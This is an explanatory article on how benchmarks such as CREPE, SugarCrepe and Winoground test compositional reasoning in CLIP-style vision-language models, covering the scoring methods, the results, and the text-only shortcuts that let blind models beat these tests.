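# Ranjay Krishna and co-authors on compositional reasoning in vision-language models: CREPE and SugarCrepe

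## What compositionality tests ask of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes in both images and text. Compositionality means understanding a whole from its parts and how they combine. A photograph of a black dog beside a white cat has the same parts as one of a white dog beside a black cat, but the colours and animals are paired differently. People see the difference at once. Since 2022 researchers have built a series of benchmarks to test whether vision-language models can tell such scenes apart.

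*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reported that the vision-language models it tested largely cannot reason compositionally. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then showed that programs with no access to the image could beat vision-language models on nearly all the benchmark tasks it examined. Ranjay Krishna, a computer vision researcher at the University of Washington, is the senior author of both papers, but the findings are the work of their teams. Zixian Ma, Jerry Hong and Mustafa Omer Gul were joint first authors of CREPE, and Cheng-Yu Hsieh and Jieyu Zhang of SugarCrepe.

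Krishna was also the lead author of Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images in which crowd workers marked the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. CREPE takes its test items from those annotations. Krishna later led development of Molmo, a family of models that handle images and text, at the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Krishna was expected to join Mustafa Suleyman's organisation at Microsoft, where Suleyman leads the superintelligence team, while keeping the university post.

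### How CLIP scores a caption

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model from OpenAI, and others built like it. CLIP does not write captions. It produces a number for how well a given caption matches a given image. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe it, an image encoder turns the picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder turns the caption into another vector of the same length. The matching score is the cosine similarity of the two:

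s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Here f(I) is the image's vector and g(T) is the caption's. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two encoders work separately, so the caption's information about who wears what has to fit into a single vector before the model compares it with the image.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the computer scores every image against every caption, and training then adjusts the encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower those of all the mismatched ones. For image i in a batch of N, the quantity to minimise is

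−log [ exp(c · s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(c · s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

where j runs over all N captions and c is a multiplier that the model learns, with a cap of 100. The loss is small when the true caption clearly outscores the other 32,767. A matching term does the same job for each caption against all the images.

The team chose this method for its efficiency. An earlier version predicted the wording of each caption. It learned the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted a "bag of words", the caption's words without their order. Replacing word prediction with whole-caption matching made learning about four times faster again. The final text encoder receives the words in order, but how much that order helps it match captions to images depends on what else is in the batch.

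### One test item, worked through

Suppose the image shows a girl in white facing a man in black, an example that Hsieh and colleagues use. The model receives the image and two candidate captions:

- "a girl in white facing a man in black"
- "a girl in black facing a man in white"

If CLIP gives the correct caption a score of 0.31 and the other 0.29 (invented numbers), the item counts as a success because the correct caption scored higher. If the scores were 0.30 and 0.31 instead, it would count as a failure. The size of the gap doesn't affect the result. This format is called image-to-text retrieval, in which the model is given an image and picks its caption from a set.

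The wrong caption here is a hard negative, made by slightly changing the correct one. Ma and colleagues explain why ordinary retrieval sets are inadequate. If an image has the caption "plant inside a yellow vase on top of a black television" and no other caption in the set mentions a plant and a television, a model can find the right one from those two nouns without knowing what is on top of what. If the set also contains "a black television", that caption is true of the image too, so counting it as an error would be unfair. A hard negative such as "man inside a yellow vase on top of a black television" avoids both problems as long as it is false of the image, which is not guaranteed when a program writes the captions.

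Swapping words in a caption tests sensitivity to their arrangement much more directly than replacing a word does. A text encoder that simply adds up one vector per word would produce identical sums for the two captions about the girl and the man, because they contain exactly the same words. The captions would get the same score, and the model could only guess. Replacing "man" with "dog" makes the sums differ, so the model could pick the right caption by checking whether the picture contains a man or a dog, without identifying who is wearing white. A model can therefore score well on replacements with very little compositionality.

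The usual measure is Recall@1, the share of test items on which the correct caption gets the highest score. Random guessing among k candidates is right 1/k of the time. Chance is therefore 50% in SugarCrepe, which has two candidates per item, and 16.7% in the part of CREPE that tests longer captions, which has six (one correct caption and five hard negatives). A Recall@1 of 40% would be more than twice chance on the six-candidate test but below chance on the two-candidate one, so raw scores from the two benchmarks cannot be compared directly.

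### Why training may reward the right words in any order

In training, CLIP has to match each image to its caption among 32,768 captions drawn from the web. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, few if any of the other captions will mention both a horse and grass, and almost certainly none will read "the grass is eating the horse". Recognising the two nouns is enough to find the right caption. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that ignoring word order is therefore a workable shortcut, and that this kind of training does little to make a model use word order.

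Their evidence comes from ordinary retrieval on COCO, a dataset of photographs with human-written captions. They shuffled all the words within each caption and measured how often models still found the right caption for an image. CLIP's Recall@1 fell from 50.3% to 34.1%, and that of BLIP, a later vision-language model, fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. The test set has 5,000 images, so chance is far below 1%, and a model can evidently match many images to their captions even when the words are scrambled.

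Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, which seems to understate the effect on CLIP, whose score dropped by about a third. CLIP was making some use of word order, but it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from lost meaning and how much from giving the text encoder strings unlike its usual input. Extending the result from test sets to training is a hypothesis. The experiment shows that retrieval on COCO and a similar dataset, Flickr30k, needs little knowledge of arrangement. If the web pairs used to train CLIP are similar in this respect, as seems likely, then a model can reach low training loss with little of that knowledge too.

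### The benchmarks of 2022 and 2023

The benchmarks differ in what they change and in whether the model chooses between captions or between images.

VL-CheckList, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), pairs each correct caption with a wrong one made by replacing a single object, attribute or relation. For example, a red apple becomes a green one, or a cat on a table becomes a cat under it. CLIP scored 82.8% on objects, 67.9% on attributes and 64.2% on relations, where chance is 50%. Within relations, it scored 74.1% on actions but only 49.1% on spatial terms, no better than guessing. Because every wrong caption is made by replacement, even the good score on objects is mainly evidence that CLIP recognises objects.

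Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order) benchmark, which has more than 50,000 test cases. Two of its four tasks pair a correct caption with one in which words are swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the ...". CLIP scored around 60% on both tasks, where chance is 50%. Nearly two thirds of the relation items concern "to the left of" and "to the right of", and no model in the comparison scored above 52% on those. The other two tasks present a caption alongside four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on COCO captions and 59% on Flickr30k captions. Those scores are poor for telling a sentence from a jumble, but they are well above chance. They fit the shuffling experiment in showing that CLIP uses word order, but only weakly.

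*Cola* (Ray, Radenovic and colleagues, including Krishna, 2023) tests whether a model can find the image that matches a text query among distractors that contain the same objects and attributes in the wrong combination. The benchmark has about 1,200 queries over some 30,000 images, although Hsieh and colleagues count only 210 examples in its final evaluation set. Most benchmarks change the text rather than the image, largely because suitable images are much harder to get than suitable captions. A program can swap two words in a sentence, but somebody has to find or make a photograph of the swapped scene.

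Winoground, by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), tests both matching captions to images and matching images to captions. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Expert annotators wrote the captions and chose the images.

A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. Returning to the girl and the man, and again with invented numbers:

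| | "girl in white, man in black" | "girl in black, man in white" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1: girl in white, man in black | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Image 2: girl in black, man in white | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The *text score* counts an example as a success only if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. This example passes, since 0.31 is higher than 0.29 in the first row and 0.34 is higher than 0.33 in the second. The *image score* requires each caption to score higher with its own image than with the other image. Here the example fails, because the first caption describes image 1 but scores 0.33 with image 2 and only 0.31 with image 1. The *group score* requires success on both, so the example fails that too.

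Chance is 25% on both the text score and the image score, because a guessing model must get two binary choices right on each. The group score requires both correct pairings to outscore both incorrect ones. Of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores, 4 meet this condition, so chance is 16.7%, which matches chance with six candidates only by coincidence.

Crowd workers reached 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on the group score. The version of CLIP that Thrush and colleagues tested reached 30.8%, 10.5% and 8.0%, and none of the other models got above chance on images or groups either. The invented table shows how scores can fall below chance. A model that scores one image higher whatever the caption says will always fail the image score, whereas random guessing would pass a quarter of the time. So these results show that the models fail to match captions with images, not that they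 systematically invert meaning.

In the paired format, each caption is correct for one image and wrong for the other, so a program that rates the captions without looking at the images will choose the same one both times and get a text score of zero. In VL-CheckList, ARO and CREPE, the altered caption is always the wrong one, so these tests can contain text shortcuts, which are differences in wording, plausibility or length that reveal the correct caption without the image.

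Winoground's protection keeps it small, at 400 examples, and some of its difficulty has little to do with composition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite work by Anuj Diwan and co-authors, who argue that many examples also require common sense or knowledge of the world. People get some of them wrong too. All ten crowd workers who saw "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" accepted it for both images, including the one where the kid is looking through the glass at somebody else. CLIP got a text score of 80.8% on 26 examples with some of the shortest and least compositional captions, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". In a test this small, a handful of such cases can shift a score by a point or more.

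## CREPE: testing models on new combinations and longer captions

Winoground stayed small because people had to write its captions and find matching images. Ma and colleagues instead used a program to generate hundreds of thousands of hard negatives for CREPE from Visual Genome annotations.

Those annotations are scene graphs, diagrams of an image whose nodes are objects, attributes and relations, with links showing which belongs to which. Ma and colleagues call each node an *atom*. A *compound* is the smallest combination of atoms, either an attribute attached to an object ("black dog") or two objects joined by a relation ("man hugs child"). "A yellow vase on top of a television" has four atoms (yellow, vase, on top of, television) and two compounds (yellow vase, vase on top of television).

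CREPE measures *systematicity*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar atoms, and *productivity*, the ability to understand expressions of any complexity. It approximates the latter with captions of 4 to 12 atoms.

### Finding combinations a model has not seen

A model that recognises a purple umbrella may have been trained on many captions containing "purple umbrella". Testing systematicity requires two words that each appeared in the training captions but never as a pair, and finding them requires access to those captions. Ma and colleagues therefore used seven CLIP-style models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, each trained on one of three public collections of image-text pairs: CC-12M (12 million pairs), YFCC-15M (15 million) and LAION-400M (400 million).

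They ran a program called the Stanford Scene Graph Parser over the training captions to extract objects and relations, and used the spaCy language library to pick out adjectives as attributes. This gave them a list of the atoms and compounds in each collection. They then parsed the test captions, which are short descriptions of regions in Visual Genome images, and sorted them into three splits:

- **Seen compounds:** every compound in the caption occurs somewhere in the training captions.
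- **Unseen compounds:** every atom occurs in training, but at least one compound does not.
- **Unseen atoms:** at least one atom never occurs in training.

The sorting depends on the training data. "Purple couch" is an unseen compound for YFCC-15M but a seen one for LAION-400M.

The main comparison is between seen and unseen compounds. Ma and colleagues found that the atoms in both splits had similar frequencies in training, so the comparison isn't skewed by rarer words in the unseen compounds. They couldn't generate enough valid hard negatives for the unseen-atoms split, so they tested it only with ordinary retrieval. In that test, ViT-L-14, trained on LAION-400M, had to find the right caption among 1,855. It succeeded 38.2% of the time on seen compounds, 32.7% on unseen compounds and 26.4% on unseen atoms.

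In a hand check of 20 captions per collection, the parser found 81% of the object-relation-object triplets in YFCC-15M, 64% in CC-12M and only 40% in LAION-400M, where captions often look more like keyword lists than sentences. Because it missed the rest, some compounds labelled unseen must have been in the training data. Ma and colleagues reply that this mislabelling would make the unseen split easier, so it cannot explain a drop in scores.

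### Building longer captions and their hard negatives

For the productivity test, a program takes a random walk through an image's scene graph, starting at one object and adding connected compounds until it has the required number of atoms. It then crops the image to the region they occupy. A template produces the four-atom captions, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes the longer ones. Raters judged 87.9% of a sample of GPT-3's captions to be faithful to the image.

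Ma and colleagues illustrate the scale by adding details to the four-atom vase caption above. It has five atoms once the television is described as black, seven once a plant is added inside the vase, and ten once all this is placed "in front of an old computer".

Each test item pairs the correct caption with hard negatives of one kind:

| Test | Change | Correct caption | Hard negative | Negatives per item |
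|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Replace one atom | a grill on top of the porch | a grill underneath the porch | 4 |
| Systematicity | Split a compound into two wrong ones | a pink car | a blue car and a pink toy | 6 |
| Productivity | Replace one atom | yellow vase on top of television | red vase on top of television | 5 |
| Productivity | Swap atoms | yellow vase on top of television | yellow television on top of vase | 5 |
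| Productivity | Negate | (same caption) | there is no yellow vase on top of television | 5 |

A careless replacement can produce another true caption. If a dog is white and furry but the annotators recorded only "white", changing "white dog" to "furry dog" leaves the caption true. The program therefore uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, to choose an opposite or a word from the same broad category, such as another colour. Ma and colleagues also used language models to select sensible replacements and remove swaps that didn't change the meaning.

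### Scores on unseen compounds

These are the Recall@1 scores, in per cent, for four of the seven models in the last version of the paper by Ma and colleagues. The arrows run from the score on seen compounds to the score on unseen compounds.

| Training data and image encoder | One atom replaced | Compound split | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0 | 14.3 | 9.1 |
| CC-12M, ResNet-50 | 39.3 → 34.9 | 48.0 → 45.3 | 23.3 → 20.0 |
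| YFCC-15M, ResNet-50 | 43.4 → 39.5 | 42.1 → 39.8 | 23.4 → 20.1 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-32 | 55.3 → 42.8 | 52.3 → 54.8 | 34.3 → 28.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 59.1 → 47.9 | 57.1 → 60.8 | 39.4 → 33.8 |

When the set included both kinds of negative, scores fell by 2 to 4 points for the CC-12M and YFCC-15M models and by 5 to 6 for the LAION-400M models. With only single-atom replacements, scores for the LAION-400M models fell by 11 to about 12.5 points. These figures depend on the version of the test. In the conference paper, the largest drops were 7.9 points with both kinds of negative and 9.4 with only single-atom replacements.

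The LAION-400M models' higher starting scores only partly explain their larger losses. On single-atom replacements, the CC-12M model lost about 23% of its margin over chance, while the LAION-400M model ViT-B-32 lost about 36%.

The results on compound negatives fit less well with a general weakness on new combinations. With these negatives, all four LAION-400M models scored 2 to 4 points higher on unseen compounds than on seen ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that these negatives are easy because they contain more wrong details and are always longer than the correct caption. That would explain high scores on both splits, but not the higher scores on unseen compounds.

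The splits also differ in the kinds of captions they contain. Looking at individual items, Ma and colleagues found that the seen split for LAION-400M consisted mostly of two-atom captions such as "purple couch", while the unseen split had more relations, such as "curtains on the window". One model, ViT-B-16, had particular trouble with "on", and scored "boat on the polish" above the correct caption, "boat on the water". Some of the drop may therefore arise because relations are harder than colours, whether or not the model has seen them before. Comparing seen and unseen compounds of the same type would separate the effect of novelty from the difficulty of relations.

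### What ImageNet accuracy and model size predict

Ma and colleagues compared CREPE scores with accuracy on ImageNet, where a model must name the main object in a photograph. Across the seven models, ImageNet accuracy explained 98.4% of the variation (R²) in Recall@1 on seen compounds and 87.7% on unseen ones. They nevertheless concluded that ImageNet accuracy does not predict systematicity.

The two findings are compatible because better object recognition can raise a model's scores on both seen and unseen compounds without changing the gap between them. Suppose one model scores 40% on seen compounds and 35% on unseen ones, while another scores 60% and 55% and is also better on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy then rises with the scores on both splits, yet each model loses five points when the combination is new. The correlations are less impressive than they look, since they come from only seven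 models, four of which had far more training data and did better on nearly everything.

The claim that model size has no effect is also about the gap. Among the LAION-400M models, ViT-L-14 outscored the smaller ViT-B-32 on both splits with every kind of negative. The gap also narrowed on single-atom replacements, from about 12.5 points for ViT-B-32 to about 11 for ViT-L-14 in the last version of the paper, and from 9.4 to 6.0 in the conference version. In the conference appendix, Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models might be more systematic, but in their conference talk they concluded that compositionality is "NOT likely to emerge" from larger models or training sets. Four models trained on a single dataset are too few to predict this either way.

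### Scores on longer captions

On single-atom replacements, the average Recall@1 of the seven OpenCLIP models fell from 24.0% at four atoms to 17.0% at eight and 13.5% at twelve. Chance is 16.7%. These averages come from Ma and colleagues' published results for each model. ALBEF, which had extra training in judging whether an image and a caption match, did better but also fell, from 38.7% to 24.3%.

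In ordinary retrieval, with no hard negatives, longer captions *raised* scores. ViT-L-14 went from 22.1% at four atoms to 40.3% at twelve, probably because a short caption is often true of several images. So the models could use a long caption to match it with an image, but they often failed to distinguish it from a caption with one part wrong. This may not be a failure of composition, because one wrong atom is a smaller share of a twelve-atom caption than of a four-atom one, and may change the caption's single vector less.

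With swaps, by contrast, there is little sign that longer captions made the models worse. From six atoms to twelve, the average stayed between about 12% and 15%, always below chance, and was slightly higher at twelve than at six. The averages at four and five atoms were higher, but they come from only 27 and 36 test items.

Results on negation did not decline as expected either. The average for five of OpenAI's own CLIP models rose from 11.9% at four atoms to 30.5% at twelve.

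A model can score below chance even if it usually gives the correct caption a higher matching score than a given false one. The 16.7% chance level applies when all six candidates are interchangeable, but here five of them are edits of the sixth. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the matching score, independently of the others, the correct caption would win only when all five edits lowered the score, which would happen (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 3%. If the edits are independent, a Recall@1 of 13.5% means that a single edit lowers the score about 67% of the time, since 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.135. The corresponding figure at four atoms is about 75%. Real edits are not independent, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that the models had a weak ability to detect wrong atoms even in the longest captions.

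### How much the label errors matter

Two raters checked samples of the hard negatives, which are supposed to be false descriptions of the image. Ma and colleagues report that 83.7% of the productivity negatives and 86.0% of the systematicity negatives were false. The rest were true or not clearly false, so a model could lose a point for choosing an acceptable caption. In their appendix, 91.6% of single-atom replacements were false, compared with 70.1% of swaps and 72.4% of negations.

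A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the consequences for swaps. Each item has five negatives. Suppose that each has an independent probability p = 0.3 of being true, and that a perfect model rejects every false caption and picks at random among the true ones. If X of the negatives are true, the model picks the caption labelled correct with probability 1/(1 + X). Averaged over all possible values of X, this gives

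(1 − (1 − p)⁶) / (6p) = (1 − 0.7⁶) / 1.8 ≈ 0.49

A perfect model would therefore score about 49%. The OpenCLIP models' 12% to 15% is far below that, so label errors cannot explain the poor results on swaps. For single-atom replacements, with an error rate of 8.4%, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 81%, which leaves an even larger gap to explain. The errors would matter much more for a good model, because a score of 45% on swaps could be close to the ceiling.

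The 49% ceiling is probably too low. Negatives that are actually true of the image are likely to occur together, for example when the scene graph omits a fact about the image. In the extreme case, where either all five negatives are true or none is, the ceiling rises to 75%. The swap error rate may also be out of date. The three rates in the appendix average 78.0%, close to the 78.1% overall figure in an earlier version of the paper and well below the later 83.7%, so the appendix rates may describe the negatives before the extra filtering.

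Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the noise could hinder the evaluation of better models. They also note that nearly all their evidence comes from models trained like CLIP, so their findings may not apply to other models. The third limitation they name is that CREPE has hard-negative captions but no hard-negative images, so it cannot test whether a model would choose the right picture for a caption.

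Ma and colleagues report that people scored 100% on the systematicity test, for both seen and unseen compounds, which is hard to reconcile with the error rates. If 14% of the negatives are true and errors are independent, someone who judged every caption correctly would still score only about 76% with four negatives and 53% with all ten. The two raters also disagreed on about one negative in six. The conference paper and its appendix do not give the number of people or items behind the 100%, so the sample may have been small or unusually clean. People may also have recognised the original caption by its wording, since "boat on the water" is more plausible than "boat on the polish" even without the picture. Hsieh and colleagues later found that programs without access to the images could beat CLIP by exploiting such differences.

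## SugarCrepe: testing the benchmarks with models that never see the image

A blind model chooses between captions without receiving the image, so it can beat chance only by using text shortcuts. Hsieh and colleagues ran two blind models on CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList. One was Vera, a language model that rates how plausible a statement is given common sense. The other was a small language model that rates whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model scored every candidate caption, and its answer was the caption it scored highest.

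One of the wrong captions in CREPE is "olives and grapes inside a plate". Food sits on plates, not inside them, so Vera can reject the caption without a photograph. Other wrong captions are stranger, such as "Ground in a basket on the flowers" in CREPE and "Sheep is hardwood" in VL-CheckList. The scrambled captions in ARO are also ungrammatical. All three benchmarks have this problem because a program that changes words at random rarely produces a plausible scene, while the correct captions describe real photographs, and most real scenes are plausible. CREPE also used language models to choose sensible replacements, but its wrong captions were still less plausible overall than the correct ones.

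These are the scores in per cent. The CLIP column gives the best score among 17 models on each task, which favours CLIP in the comparison.

| Task | Chance | Best CLIP | Vera | Grammar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, one atom replaced | 16.7 | 27.6 | 43.7 | 18.2 |
| CREPE, atoms swapped | 16.7 | 32.7 | 70.8 | 50.9 |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7 | 31.3 | 66.2 | 9.8 |
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 53.9 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
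| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 63.4 | 82.6 | 58.4 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 20.0 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 74.3 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20.0 | 52.5 | 63.5 | 76.3 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50.0 | 87.9 | 82.5 | 58.0 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50.0 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 52.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50.0 | 77.0 | 85.7 | 68.5 |

Vera beat the best CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks, all except objects in VL-CheckList. The grammar model beat it on only four. The grammar model's scores on CREPE's replacements and negations are near or below chance, so the weakness in those tasks is implausible content rather than bad grammar. Krishna and Zixian Ma co-wrote both CREPE and SugarCrepe, so they were criticizing their own recent benchmark.

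The table does not show that CLIP used these shortcuts. On CREPE's swaps, a model that saw only the text scored 70.8%, while no CLIP model scored above 32.7%. The shortcuts make high scores hard to interpret, since a model could raise its score by learning to reject odd sentences, but they don't explain scores as low as CLIP's.

### Writing more plausible wrong captions

SugarCrepe starts from COCO images and their captions. Hsieh and colleagues gave ChatGPT worked examples and told it to write a fluent, logical sentence describing a different scene. The older rule-based method had changed "in the water" to "in the soda" in the caption "Two adult bears play fight in the water", whereas ChatGPT replaced the bears with a flock of ducks.

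The team then compared each new caption with its image and removed any that were still true. They also left out two kinds of negatives found in earlier benchmarks: shuffled sentences, which are rarely fluent, and negations, which a model can detect from the word "no" or "not".

The final set has 7,512 items in seven categories. These examples come from the prompts for ChatGPT:

| Category | Items | Change to the correct caption |
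|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | a *man* making pizzas → a *woman* making pizzas |
| Replace attribute | 788 | a *blue* bike → a *red* bike |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | a table *near* the kitchen → a table *far from* the kitchen |
| Swap object | 246 | a cat on a *laptop* next to a *person* → a cat on a *person* next to a *laptop* |
| Swap attribute | 666 | *pink* shirt, *blue* umbrella → *blue* shirt, *pink* umbrella |
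| Add object | 2,062 | an elephant → an elephant *and a squirrel* |
| Add attribute | 692 | three people → three *elderly* people |

Swaps, the most direct test of arrangement, make up only 12% of the items. Many captions do not contain two objects or two attributes that can be swapped without making the caption nonsensical.

A rater compared 100 SugarCrepe captions of each kind with rule-based versions. For swaps, SugarCrepe's caption made more sense in 68 cases and less in 4, with 28 ties. The advantage was smaller for replacements, where its caption made more sense in 29 cases and less in 11, with 60 ties.

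### Balancing the captions against two scorers

Better writing did not guarantee that the correct and incorrect captions would look equally plausible. Hsieh and colleagues therefore added a last step, adversarial refinement, which discards items until the two blind models do no better than chance. For each item they computed two gaps:

g₁ = Vera(correct) − Vera(negative)

g₂ = Grammar(correct) − Grammar(negative)

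Each gap lies between −1 and 1, and a blind model picks the correct caption when its gap is positive. The procedure places every item on a 100 × 100 grid according to its two gaps. Each cell is 0.02 wide and has a mirror image on the opposite side of the point (0, 0).

Suppose, with invented counts, that 40 items have a Vera gap between 0.20 and 0.22 and a grammar gap between 0.04 and 0.06. The mirrored cell, where the gaps are the same size but negative, holds 10 items. Both models get the 40 right and the 10 wrong, so each scores 80%. The procedure keeps all 10 items from the smaller cell and a random 10 from the larger one, which lowers each model's score to 50%.

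Across the seven categories of the finished set, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, and the grammar model scored exactly 50.0%. A rule that combined the two scores, such as by adding them, would also score near 50%, because nearly every item it got right would have a mirrored item it got wrong.

A third scorer could still beat chance after this filtering. If the negative is the longer caption in all 20 remaining items, a program that always picks the shorter caption gets every one right, even though Vera and the grammar model are both at 50%. Because the team used those two models' scores to select the items, blind scores near 50% confirm that the procedure worked as designed but cannot rule out other text shortcuts. Hsieh and colleagues warned in their appendix that the two biases they had targeted might not be the only ones a model could exploit.

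### Blind captioners on SugarCrepe

Other teams soon tried different scorers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used BLIP, which can write captions as well as match them to images. A captioning model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the image and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole caption t given the image i:

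P(t | i) = P(t₁ | i) × P(t₂ | t₁, i) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, i)

Lin and colleagues estimated how likely a caption is regardless of the image by feeding BLIP random noise in place of a photograph. BLIP chose the correct SugarCrepe caption 75.9% of the time on Replace, 77.1% on Swap and 70.9% on Add. CLIP, with the real images, scored 80.8%, 63.3% and 75.1%, almost 14 points below BLIP on Swap. With noise images, BLIP also scored about 99% on ARO's word-order tasks and between 55% and 70% on the three parts of CREPE.

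General language models did less well than BLIP on SugarCrepe. OPT, the best of the three on Replace and Swap, scored 58.5% on Replace, 66.6% on Swap and 45.8% on Add. BLIP probably did better because it had learned what image captions look like, rather than plausible English in general.

Lin and colleagues also measured what happens when a scorer *with* the image loses the help of the text. They divided the caption's probability given the image by its probability without one:

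score = P(t | i) / P(t)^α

Raising α from 0 to 1 takes the score from keeping the whole advantage of likely wording to removing it. On SugarCrepe, this lowered BLIP's scores from 93.3%, 91.0% and 91.0% to 83.2%, 85.5% and 85.9%. On CREPE, scores fell from between 73% and 80% to between 21% and 36%. The smaller drop on SugarCrepe suggests that the repair removed much, but not all, of the advantage of likely wording. The comparison is rough because full division can overcorrect by favouring rare captions. An intermediate α gave the best SugarCrepe scores.

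The most damaging results came in June 2025. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model on web data, fine-tuned it on COCO captions, and then tested it without images. They also tested LLaMA, a general language model, in two ways that differ in how they treat a caption's length. The scores are in per cent:

| Category | CLIP | Blind captioner | LLaMA, summed | LLaMA, per token |
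|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 90.9 | 71.6 | 46.3 | 43.2 |
| Replace attribute | 80.0 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 |
| Replace relation | 69.2 | 81.6 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Swap object | 61.4 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| Swap attribute | 64.0 | 78.4 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Add object | 77.2 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Add attribute | 68.2 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 51.6 |
| Average | 72.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 52.5 |

The blind captioner beat CLIP on five of the seven categories, and by 9.5 points on average. Another version, trained entirely without images, averaged 82.3%. Fine-tuning on COCO accounts for only 3 to 4 points of these averages.

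CLIP scored higher than the blind captioner on replaced objects (90.9% against 71.6%) and replaced attributes. Its score on objects must depend a good deal on the image. On swaps it scored lower than the blind captioner, so it was not fully using the shortcuts there.

The results on Add also weaken an earlier claim. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that their captioning models scored about 99% on Add when given the images. They took their SugarCrepe results as strong evidence that captioning teaches abilities that CLIP's training does not. They had tested a blind captioner on ARO, where it scored close to the captioners that saw the images, but they reported no such test on SugarCrepe, noting that a blind model was no better than chance there. Udandarao and colleagues got nearly the same Add scores from the same type of model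 without images. Tschannen and colleagues had noticed that one of their models failed on Add only where the correct caption contained a typing error, such as "toliet", as one would expect if the model was choosing by the wording. Their results on Replace and Swap (88.2% and 84.0%) are better evidence for their claim, since they are well above the blind captioner's.

### The length shortcut

LLaMA scored 92.0% on added objects by one method and 16.3% by the other, with the same captions. Both methods use log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text. Every token's probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the sum. The hard negatives in Add are the original captions with something inserted, which makes them longer. Summing therefore favours the correct caption simply because it is shorter.

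Averaging over the tokens can have the opposite effect. For example, an invented caption of 10 tokens might have a total of −30, an average of −3. Adding "and a squirrel" might contribute three more tokens and −6. The total falls to −36, which favors the original caption, but the average rises to about −2.8, which favors the longer, wrong one. If added phrases are usually easier to predict than the rest of the sentence, that would explain why LLaMA's per-token score was far below chance. In a test with two options, a score that low is as revealing as a high one, because a program that always chose the opposite caption would get about 84%.

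Add items make up 37% of SugarCrepe, so the choice of scoring method can change the overall result. In *Whispers from the Neighbors*, Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026) reported that GPT-2, an older language model, scored 97% to 98% on ARO's word-order tasks but only 44.4% on SugarCrepe, which they called the exception. Weighting LLaMA's results by the number of items in each category gives 44.9% with per-token scores and 71.3% with summed ones. The closeness of the per-token figure to GPT-2's 44.4% suggests that GPT-2's result reflects per-token scoring and does not show that SugarCrepe is free of shortcuts. Another of Vo and colleagues' image-free tests scored 63.1% by choosing the caption more similar to human captions of a different, randomly chosen image.

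Length cannot be the whole explanation. The blind captioner also used per-token scores, and it still got 97.8% on added objects and 99.3% on added attributes. The prompt may partly explain the attribute result, because it told ChatGPT to add something "plausible but uncommon". A model that has learned which descriptions are common can pick out the uncommon one.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested two models from the same family as the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for filtering, but trained for other language tasks. These two scored 88.5% and 96.6% on added objects, while the filtering model scored 46.2%. Balancing the benchmark against one model had not stopped closely related models from scoring well without the images.

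### Proposals for harder-to-game benchmarks

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking the correct and incorrect captions from the same source, so that both are human-written or both machine-written. In SugarCrepe, people wrote all the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote all the incorrect ones, so a model can succeed by telling the two styles apart. Using the same source would remove the difference in style, but not necessarily a difference in length.

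They also recommend several correct and incorrect captions per image. More incorrect captions lower the score from guessing, but they help little if they all share a flaw. CREPE had five per item, and Vera still found the correct caption among its swaps 70.8% of the time. Adding *correct* captions seems more promising, particularly if they are edited in the same way as the incorrect ones. Udandarao and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by a team that included Hsieh and Krishna as one example.

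The third recommendation is to match several images with several captions at once, as Winoground does, so that a preference for likely wording no longer helps. Lin and colleagues found that BLIP's captioning score, which exceeded 90% on every part of SugarCrepe, reached only 27.5% on Winoground's text score, where chance is 25%. Removing the influence of wording raised it to 33.7%. Suitable images are scarce, though, and generating them with a program could create a similar shortcut in the images, since a model may be able to tell a generated picture from a photograph.

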